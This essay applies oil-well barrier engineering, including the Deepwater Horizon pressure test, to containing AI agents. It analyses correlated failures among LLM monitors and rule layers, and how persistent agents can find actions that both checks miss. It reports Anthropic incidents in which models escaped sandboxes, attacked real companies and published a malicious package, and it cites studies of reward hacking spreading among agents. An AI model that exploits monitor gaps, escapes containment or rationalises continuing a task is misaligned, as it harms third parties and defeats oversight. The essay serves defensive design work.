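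A monitor that never sees an agent's reasoning may miss a plan that looks harmless one command at a time, because the reasoning can reveal what the agent is trying to do before its actions do. It would probably be better to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions and independent records, and to let either stop the run. Network equipment, for example, can record that a connection went to the public internet, whatever the agent has written about it.

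Anthropic's live blocking monitors did better, catching this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. But these tests used known incidents, and some used monitors built afterwards, so they are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle new incidents. They also don't show whether the live monitors did better because they depended less on the agent's account.

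Human approvers have this problem whenever they read an agent's summary instead of the command. Suppose the database agent asks to delete 40,000 rows and describes them as duplicates. If the agent is wrong, an engineer who checks only the description will approve the mistake. The engineer needs a count or a sample that comes directly from the database.

### Failures that spread from one barrier to the next

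The secondary barrier has to withstand the load it faces after the primary one fails. For example, when a well loses its mud column, the casing and cement have to hold gas pressure that they did not have to hold before, and a barrier that looked sound under normal conditions may fail.

A failure can also spread through a connection that nobody thought about. In a case presented by Offshore Norge (2017), the Norwegian oil and gas industry association, a crew had cut the production tubing in a well and was pressure-testing a connector. The pressure travelled down thin control lines, which the cut had probably missed, and opened the valves that formed the primary barrier, letting gas into the well. A few hours later, the crew was preparing to pull out the tubing hanger, which was part of the secondary barrier, when the pressure beneath it lifted the pipe six metres and gas flowed out.

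For AI agents, the overloaded part may be the person who reviews their requests. An agent that keeps hitting the limits of its sandbox can make many requests for exceptions, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Automatic checks can fail under load in a cruder way. If a monitor lets commands through whenever it takes too long to answer, commands will go unchecked when it is overloaded.

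Cheating may spread from AI agents to the agents that check them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat helped little, and the agents went on cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

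As a precaution, each review could go to a fresh instance that sees only the finished work and the criteria. This would not help with weaknesses that the reviewer and the instance that did the work both inherit from their base model.

### One agent that can act on both barriers

The mud column and the blowout preventer in a well may have no mechanical part in common and still depend on one person's decisions. The reservoir pushes on every part of the well, but it cannot operate the valves as the driller can. The same driller may control both the mud pumps and the preventer, and someone who misreads the situation could let the mud column fail and leave the preventer open.

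The database agent is in a similar position, since its cloud credentials may let it change the proxy, the action gate and the monitor. It might do so without intending any harm. For example, while trying to finish a slow update, it might find that the proxy is blocking a download, treat this as a fault and change the proxy's settings to fix it.

Agents can also be persistent. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 met several obstacles before it published its package, and when one approach failed, it looked for another. A second barrier may therefore face an agent that has already spent hours learning about the first, so that barrier should not rely on secrets or access the agent could have picked up along the way.

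### A test for independence

The following test is a proposal based on these cases. It should be applied separately to each harmful effect, because two barriers may be independent against copying data but not against deleting it.

1. Do the barriers share any part, including the accounts, machines and login services they run on?
2. Could one mistake, defect or supplier make both fail?
3. Do both rely on the same information, and could the agent have written or altered it?
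4. If one barrier fails, could this overload the other or give the agent a way through it?
5. Could one person or agent change or switch off both?

If any answer is yes, the company should remove the dependence where it can. If it can't, it should record what the barriers share, analyse the risk and add something to compensate for it.

The planned barriers against copying customer data do fairly well on this test. The company would manage the secondary barrier (the outer network boundary and the sharing ban) from a different cloud account than the primary barrier.

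Separate accounts often sit under a single master account, and whoever controls the master account controls both barriers. The company may not be able to remove the master account, but it can require that every use of it involve two people and set off an alarm.

The most likely shared mistake is a wrong entry in the list of approved destinations, because an engineer who sets up the outer boundary may copy the proxy's list to save time. Any wrong entry would then open both barriers. A different person should write the second list, starting from what the database needs to send out.

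Even two carefully written lists would depend on the same information if both filtered traffic only by destination. The upload from Claude Cowork went to an approved destination but into an attacker's account, so a second list of destinations would also have allowed it. The outer boundary should check something else, such as which account will receive the data. Neither barrier relies on the agent's explanation of what it is doing, which is a strength of the design.

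If the sandbox fails, the agent may reach the machine underneath it, so that machine must not hold any credentials for the outer boundary. The company also needs to decide in advance what happens when the proxy breaks down at night. If engineers are likely to open the outer boundary to keep maintenance running, a failure of the first barrier will remove the second. Stopping maintenance until morning is safer and would probably cause little disruption.

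With its present credentials, the agent can change the proxy but cannot access the separate account. With narrower credentials, it could not reach either barrier. This could change if the company later had a second AI agent maintain the network rules and let it accept requests from the database agent.

Both barriers would still run on the same cloud provider's equipment and software. A second provider would remove this dependence but would be expensive and create new connections through which data could leave. It seems reasonable to accept a shared provider under the words "to the extent possible", if the company monitors the provider's security notices and its own access records more carefully than Statoil monitored the pressure outside its casing.

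## How much protection a second barrier adds

A separate account and a second list of rules cost money, so the company will want to know how much safer they make its database. If their failures are independent, two barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will fail together one time in ten thousand. People often assume that figure applies, but if the failures tend to happen together, the second barrier adds much less protection, and in the worst case none.

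### The product rule and correlation

Let $A$ be the event that the primary barrier fails when something tests it, and $B$ the event that the secondary barrier fails. The chance that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that the secondary barrier fails given that the primary one has failed. Independence means that the primary barrier's failure makes no difference to the secondary one. $P(B \mid A)$ then equals $P(B)$, and the two failure rates multiply. For rates of 1 in 100, this gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

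To estimate $P(B \mid A)$, the company needs to know how the secondary barrier behaves on days when the primary one has failed. Those are probably not ordinary days, so testing the secondary barrier on an ordinary day may give the wrong value.

With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two failure rates and $\varphi$ for the correlation between the failures, the general formula is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = p_A p_B + \varphi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

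The correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 for two equally reliable barriers that always fail together. If each barrier fails 1 time in 100, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance of a joint failure from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, roughly eleven times as high. Even a weak correlation has a large effect because independent barriers would so rarely fail together.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually describe this connection with the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, cites the safety standard IEC 61508 for it and defines it as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In the simplest version, a fraction $\beta$ of each barrier's failures come from causes that defeat both barriers, and the rest are independent. If each barrier fails with probability $p$, then

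$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

Suppose each of the company's two barriers against copying fails 1 time in 100, and the database agent tries to send data somewhere it shouldn't ten times a year. (These figures are invented.)

| $\beta$ | Chance that both barriers fail | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 93 years |
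| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 years |

At $\beta = 1$, the second barrier gives the company no extra protection. At $\beta = 0.1$, common causes produce 93% of the joint failures. Making each barrier ten times more reliable then makes joint failures only about eleven times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the barriers were independent. A third barrier exposed to the same common causes would hardly help, because the chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 1,000. Halving $\beta$ would reduce joint failures more than adding the third barrier.

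The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of $\beta$, which is hard to make because a company has no long record of AI containment failures to draw on. The formula also treats common causes as events that affect both barriers from outside, like a bad batch of cement. Barriers that have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones can also fail together for a less obvious reason.

### Why separately built programs fail on the same cases

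In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a related design for its slats and flaps, in which two programs ran on different processors and the system disconnected if their outputs disagreed for too long. The expected gain depended on separately written programs failing independently.

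In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million test cases.

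Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so habits picked up at a single university would not explain them. Most were subtle mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

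The experiment covered one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson showed that the reliability of N-version programming could be lower than the product rule predicts, but they said the technique might still be useful.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Their model gives each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

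$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ is the average and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance over the inputs. The squared average is what the product rule predicts. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Two filters can miss far more harmful commands together than their separate miss rates suggest if the same commands are hard for both. Suppose the filters share no parts, neither affects the other, and each misses 1% of harmful commands. If every command has the same 1% chance of getting past each filter, both miss 1 in 10,000. Now suppose instead that 2% of the commands are hard, and each filter misses half of those and nothing else. Each filter still misses 1% overall, but both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as many.

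To show how large this effect might be, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, with a few inputs much harder than the rest. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under their assumptions.

Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the same kind of formula for an AI system that produces code and another that checks it. For two methods $A$ and $B$,

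$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where the covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence. In the example of the two filters, if the hard 2% for one filter did not overlap with the hard 2% for the other, no command would get past both.

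This suggests choosing a second barrier mainly for how differently it works from the first. A different supplier is worth having, but it does not by itself mean that the cases that are hard for one barrier will be different from those that are hard for the other.

### Yang's test of rules and model judges

Yang measured how often checks on AI agents' actions fail together, using 1,119 written examples of proposed actions. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 should only trigger a warning. The checks were a rule layer, which compares an action's text with 174 fixed patterns, and four judges. Each judge is a language model instructed to read the action and return a verdict of allow, warn, block or review (which passes the decision to a human). Three judges were Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

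The results for two pairs show the main finding. Here a miss is an action that should be blocked but gets a verdict of "allow" or "warn".

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Product rule predicts | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Adding the Haiku judge to the Opus judge roughly halved the misses. Adding the rule layer cut them by a factor of eight, although it was less accurate than the Haiku judge. The two judges behave as if nearly half their failures had a common cause (beta factor $\beta \approx 0.46$).

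Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would let through as much as the real combination does. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, then $n$ independent layers would jointly miss $g^n$. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

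For the two judges, $g$ is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} \approx 1.32$$

For the rule layer and the Opus judge, $g = \sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$ and the joint rate is 0.0125, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.06$$

So the two judges give about as much protection as one and a third layers, and the mixed pair gives as much as two. The mixed pair's value is slightly above 2 because it missed seven cases where the product rule predicts about eight, but a difference of one case could easily be chance.

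The measure needs to be read alongside its floor, the value it would have if the failures overlapped completely. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so the floor is $\ln p_{\min} / \ln g$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smaller miss rate. The floor is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the mixed pair, but it rises quickly when one layer is much worse than the other. If one layer misses 50% and the other 5%, and the worse layer misses everything the better one does, the measure is still 1.62, even though the worse layer adds no protection.

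Other pairs gave similar results. When review verdicts also counted as misses, every pair of judges was worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth between 1.86 and 2.09. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of examples. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together were worth only 1.26 layers, so using judges from different companies did not make their failures independent.

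### Accuracy alone and added protection

Yang found that the normal way to choose a second gate, comparing how many harmful actions each candidate catches alone, can be badly misleading. An extra set of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter definition. But adding the improved layer to any three of the four judges caught no case that adding the original layer would have missed. All four judges had already blocked nearly all of the actions that the new rules blocked.

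A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions. For each group of three judges, it caught two or three harmful actions that the group had missed. That is far fewer than the 17 to 28 caught by the full rule layer, but more than the cloud rules added.

Low accuracy can also limit how much an independent layer helps. The rule layer missed 53% of the actions that should be blocked in a set of cloud and infrastructure examples, which the rules had not been written to cover. An independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer missed. Yang therefore recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the whole combination.

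Each extra layer can also raise false alarms and stop harmless work. A company that adds a gate has to count both the additional harmful actions and the additional harmless actions it stops.

### When a check refers the decision to a person

GPT-5.5 marked 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, while the other judges marked between 2 and 17 each. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If a review counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%, which is close to the other judges' rates.

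This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. It also affects whether a company would do better with all four judges or with the cheaper combination of the rule layer and one judge. If reviews count as catches, the four judges missed 5 of the 560 actions, and the rule layer with one judge missed between 2 and 10, depending on the judge. If reviews count as misses, the four judges missed 19, and the cheaper combination missed fewer with any of the judges, between 7 and 14.

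Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so the data can't show which count is right. For the database agent, a referral is a catch if the action waits for an engineer's informed decision. It is a miss if the action goes ahead after a few minutes without an answer, or if the engineer approves everything.

### What Yang's results can't establish

The evidence that the rule layer and the judges failed separately is weaker than the evidence that the judges failed together. Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and any judge, but formal tests did not establish independence, partly because there were so few joint misses. The difference between rule-judge pairs and judge-judge pairs is clear only when the three sets of examples are combined. All three sets came from the project that built the rule layer, and the project had used one set to tune the rules and another to patch them.

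Every layer missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection. The rule layer's misses were only about halfway between complete overlap with the judges' misses and independence from them. Pairing the rule layer with a judge still worked better than pairing two judges, but the results on the main data are probably better than can be expected everywhere.

The study also could not separate shared difficulty from a shared mechanism. Two judges might miss the same action because it would be hard for any checker, or because language models have a particular blind spot. A different kind of checker might remove a blind spot but would not necessarily help with actions that any checker would find hard. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The remainder is not evidence of a blind spot, because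 the measure of difficulty is rough.

In 50 of 112 batches, an older version of Opus answered instead of the one requested, and usually the only sign was in the record of which model had answered. The main pattern held for both versions, but a company that measures how two checks fail together may not be running the same checks a month later.

### Correlated errors across language models

Other recent work suggests that Yang's judges are fairly typical. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether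 three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the original average came from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, and voting removed its effect. Voting did much less about the common mistake, and the groups of three that failed at all failed about 416 tests on average. Ghanem describes a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed.

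Language models also make similar errors in other kinds of work:

- *Forecasting.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people as well.
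- *Law.* *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. That figure is closer to the one that matters for containment, because any single gate in a series can stop an action without a vote. But some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and a company that let any of 15 models block an action would have to handle false alarms from all 15.

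Models' errors seem to become more correlated as the models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that is zero when two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure corrects for accuracy because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The study grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued.

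Even if better judges' failures are more correlated, two of them may still miss fewer harmful actions together, because each misses fewer. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful actions with a correlation of 0.4, and two better judges each miss 2% with a correlation of 0.7. The formula for correlated failures gives joint miss rates of 4.6% and 1.4%, so the better pair is safer. But the second judge catches more than half of what the first misses in the weaker pair, and less than a third in the better pair. As models improve, adding another model of the same kind may therefore add less protection.

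A monitor may also be too lenient towards an agent that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The judges were marking exam answers rather than looking for harmful actions, so this is only indirect evidence about monitors.

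### Agents that search for the gap

These figures are averages over a fixed set of cases, but an agent can try actions outside the test set, and it can try something else if its first attempt is blocked. The risk then depends less on the average of $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$ over all actions than on its highest value among the actions the agent can find. Two checks could together miss fewer actions on average than independent checks would, and still both miss one particular action every time.

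Seven of the 560 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and the Opus judge. If an agent picked actions at random from a similar set, its chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0125)^{100} \approx 0.72$$

or 72%. An agent that learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts, and once it had found an action that worked, it could keep using it. Yang says plainly that two equivalent layers are no protection against an attack aimed at the cases that both miss. Ghanem adds that similar models make this worse, since an input that fools one of them often fools its relatives.

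An agent that intended no harm would search in the same way if it treated each refusal as a technical fault and kept trying. Any agent that searches this way clearly makes a failure rate measured per attempt unreliable. Whether it also undermines the whole comparison with oil wells is a larger question.

Withheld credentials and closed network routes are less exposed to this problem because they do not judge actions one at a time. If the agent has no credential for the outer account, rewording a command makes no difference. These boundaries can still have flaws, such as a route left open by mistake, and a persistent agent may well find them. It is therefore safer to assume that the agent will find any flaw that exists, and to estimate the chance that both boundaries have one. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, that chance is again 1 in 10,000. It stays the same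 however many times the agent tries, provided that the agent can't create new flaws.

The company should therefore rely on boundaries to stop customer data from leaving, and use its action gate and monitor to reduce how often anything tests those boundaries. It has to let the agent change the database, so preventing bad deletions requires judging individual commands. A gate with fixed rules and a monitor based on a language model would probably do this better than two language models. The company should also limit how many refusals the agent can collect before the run stops, because after each one the agent can try another command that both checks might miss.

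## Acceptance criteria and testing before use

Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is optimistic for a boundary that nobody has tested. The database agent's proxy may have had a wrong entry in its list since an engineer set it up. A well crew has to show that each part of a barrier works before relying on it, and Standards Norway sets acceptance criteria for each kind of part.

### The table for a barrier element

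Every barrier element in the 2004 edition has a table with the same seven rows. (The 2021 edition keeps these tables in an annex, according to SPE.) The entries for the fluid column and the casing, shortened here, show how the rows work:

| Row | Fluid column | Casing |
|---|---|---|
| A. Description | The fluid in the well | The steel pipe that lines the well |
| B. Function | Press hard enough on the rock to keep reservoir fluid out | Block flow between the inside of the pipe and the space behind it |
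| C. Design, construction and selection | Pressure always equal to the reservoir's plus a defined margin | Strong enough for every load expected in the well's lifetime, after corrosion and wear |
| D. Initial test and verification | Stable fluid level; density and other critical properties within specification | Leak test at the highest pressure difference expected |
| E. Use | The crew can always top up the well, and has set a limit on losses into the rock | Storage and handling that prevent damage before installation |
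| F. Monitoring | Continuous watch on fluid level and return flow; critical properties measured every 12 hours of circulation | Continuous pressure measurement in the space between the production tubing and the casing |
| G. Failure modes | Reservoir fluid flows in | The casing leaks |

Any breach of a mandatory requirement in the rows above counts as a failure, in addition to the failures listed in row G. This rule is in the row's standard opening, which is easy to overlook. Mud that is lighter than the specified density has therefore failed as a barrier element, even if no gas has entered the well yet. Casing has also failed if the gauge that should be monitoring it is broken. With this rule, the people on shift don't have to argue about whether a missed requirement matters.

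The criteria can be very specific. For a blowout preventer, the operator needs documents showing that the shear ram can cut the particular pipe in use and seal the well afterwards. If the manufacturer can't supply them, someone has to run a test.

Many entries require a number without saying what it should be. For example, the mud needs "a defined safety margin", which the operator chooses. A similar table for AI agents could take the same approach. Nobody yet knows the right values, but a company can still be required to choose a value and write it down before the test.

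### The leak test

The crew has to leak-test a barrier before any pressure difference can act on it. The crew repeats the test at routine intervals, after replacing a part that holds pressure, when they suspect a leak, and before a part carries a load the part was not designed for. By analogy, a company that gives its agent a more capable model should test the sandbox again, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

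The test pressure should act in the same direction as the reservoir pressure would, since a seal can hold from one side and leak from the other. If this is impractical, the crew may apply pressure from the other side, provided that the part seals both ways. The crew can also lower the pressure downstream and watch for leaks, which is called an inflow test.

The crew should first test at a low pressure, 1.5 to 2 megapascals, for five minutes. The standard gives no reason, but some seals tighten as pressure pushes them into place, so a leak at low pressure can disappear at high pressure. The high-pressure test that follows has to reach at least the greatest pressure difference the part will face, without exceeding its rated working pressure. The crew has to watch and record the pressure for at least ten minutes.

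The usual limit is zero leakage, but the safety valve inside a producing well may leak up to 0.42 cubic metres of gas a minute. The crew tests this valve monthly until it has passed three times in a row, then every three months until it has passed three more times, and then every six months. If the valve leaks too much, the crew may attempt the test three times before it has to investigate and repair the valve. The crew knows the limits on leakage and retries in advance.

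An authorised person, such as the driller or drilling supervisor, must accept the result. The record should include the type of test, the pressure, the fluid, the parts tested, the time, and the volumes pumped in and let back out. Liquid hardly compresses, so if much more comes out than the calculation allows, fluid is probably entering from somewhere else.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

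On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, was preparing to leave the Macondo well, which it had drilled for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Another rig was due to finish the well later, and until then the cement at the bottom had to keep oil and gas in the rock. Two official reports reconstruct the day: the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, then the US offshore regulator.

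In the morning, the crew pumped fluid into the closed well, and the pressure held. This showed that the casing and the wellhead were sound, but it did not test the cement, which lay below a plug that blocked the pressure.

Only a negative pressure test, a kind of inflow test, could check the cement. The crew would reduce the pressure that was holding the reservoir back, as the rig's departure would do anyway, and see whether anything came in. The plan was to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet (2,550 metres) below sea level. This mud weighed roughly 650 kilograms per cubic metre more than seawater, so the pressure at the bottom would fall by

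$$\Delta p = \Delta\rho\, g h \approx 650 \times 9.81 \times 2{,}550 \approx 16 \text{ megapascals}$$

The crew closed a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the drill pipe, so that the mud still in the riser would no longer press on the well. It then opened the drill pipe on the rig to release the remaining pressure. If the cement was sound, the pressure would drop to zero and stay there after the crew closed the pipe again. A rise would mean that fluid from the reservoir was entering the well.

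The National Commission gives these readings, in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Attempt | Lowest pressure reached | Fluid that came out | Pressure after closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill pipe, just before 5 p.m. | 260 | 23 to 25 barrels, according to three witnesses | 1,262 |
| Drill pipe, about 5.30 p.m., after the crew had tightened a leaking seal | 0 | 15 barrels, where a calculation would have predicted 3 to 5 | 773, and probably still rising |
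| Drill pipe, just before 6 p.m., emptied through the kill line | 0 | 3 to 15 barrels | 1,400 |
| Kill line, from about 7.15 p.m. | 0 | Less than 1 barrel | 0 on the kill line, still 1,400 on the drill pipe |

The kill line is another pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. The reading of 1,400 psi, or 9.7 megapascals, is about what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

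The people on the rig floor found this reading strange and discussed it at length. According to BP's witnesses, a Transocean supervisor attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber seal and passed pressure to the fluid below. They said he told them this happened all the time. Transocean disputes BP's account, and the supervisor died that night. Every industry expert the commission consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, letting the fluid out would have removed the pressure.

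BP's two supervisors on the rig then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, partly because BP's permit specified that line. Nothing flowed for 30 minutes, and the group accepted the test as a success. But both pipes led into the same well, so their pressures should have matched. The most likely explanation is a blockage in the kill line. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with a thick fluid made from leftover material for plugging cracks in rock. It used this fluid because pumping it through the well avoided the cost of disposing of it as hazardous waste. Some of the fluid had leaked below the seal and may have clogged the line. A valve closed by mistake could have had the same effect.

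Shortly before 9 p.m., one of the BP supervisors phoned an engineer in Houston and described the readings. According to BOEMRE, the engineer replied that a successful test could not leave pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. But he accepted the supervisor's assurance that all was well and did not look at the live data, which he could have opened on his computer. By then the crew was replacing the rest of the mud with seawater. The well blew out at about 9.50 p.m. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf over the next 87 days.

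### Why the pass criterion has to come first

Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for a negative pressure test, and the regulator did not require one. The last written instructions for the crew contained little more than a direction to conduct the test. Nobody had calculated what pressures and volumes to expect. One BP supervisor later admitted that they had not discussed what to do if the test failed.

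The crew did have a rough criterion. When investigators asked BP's staff what a successful test looked like, two answered that there should be no flow for 30 minutes, and a third also mentioned only flow. The kill line met that criterion, but the criterion left out pressure and let the crew choose which pipe to watch. If BP had written down that morning that every pipe open to the well must stay at zero pressure for 30 minutes, with no more than five barrels let out beforehand, all four attempts in the table would have failed.

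The National Commission recommends that the test procedure state how much mud to replace, what volumes and pressures to expect, what counts as a pass, and what to do about odd readings. In its judgement, the people on the rig started out believing the cement was good, and kept testing and finding explanations until they had convinced themselves. A limit on retries, like the one for safety valves, would have made this harder.

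A group that believed in the bladder effect might still have overruled a written criterion, but someone would have had to sign a document accepting 1,400 psi where the limit was zero. That would probably have prompted at least a call to shore before the crew replaced the rest of the mud.

The kill line also shows that a reading of zero can mean either that nothing is leaking or that the gauge is cut off from the leak. A good test includes a check that the gauge would have registered a leak if there were one.

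### Four incidents with an untested boundary

The Macondo crew tested its barrier but misread the result. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, nobody had effectively tested the boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the environment, knew of the open connection.

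Anthropic started looking for incidents in July because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. That search missed some runs, and a fourth incident, from January, became known in August. Anthropic then widened the review to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the wider review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

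The harm was real but limited:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, which stayed online for about an hour. The 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that check new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
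- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Someone could easily have run a leak test in the direction of flow here by trying to open a public website from a machine inside the environment. Anthropic lists carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began as one measure that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Instead, the only statement about the boundary was an incorrect sentence in the prompt.

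### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had been misinformed, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It now found two kinds of misaligned behaviour as well as the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

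The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic changed what Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from points in its own transcript. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real network made it say more often that the target might be real, in 88% of runs instead of about 11%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, a share that should have fallen if a mistaken belief had been the whole problem. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

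These restarts began midway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they may overstate how badly a model would behave from a fresh start. But Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of them, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, when Anthropic cited it as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so the one good outcome was weak evidence.

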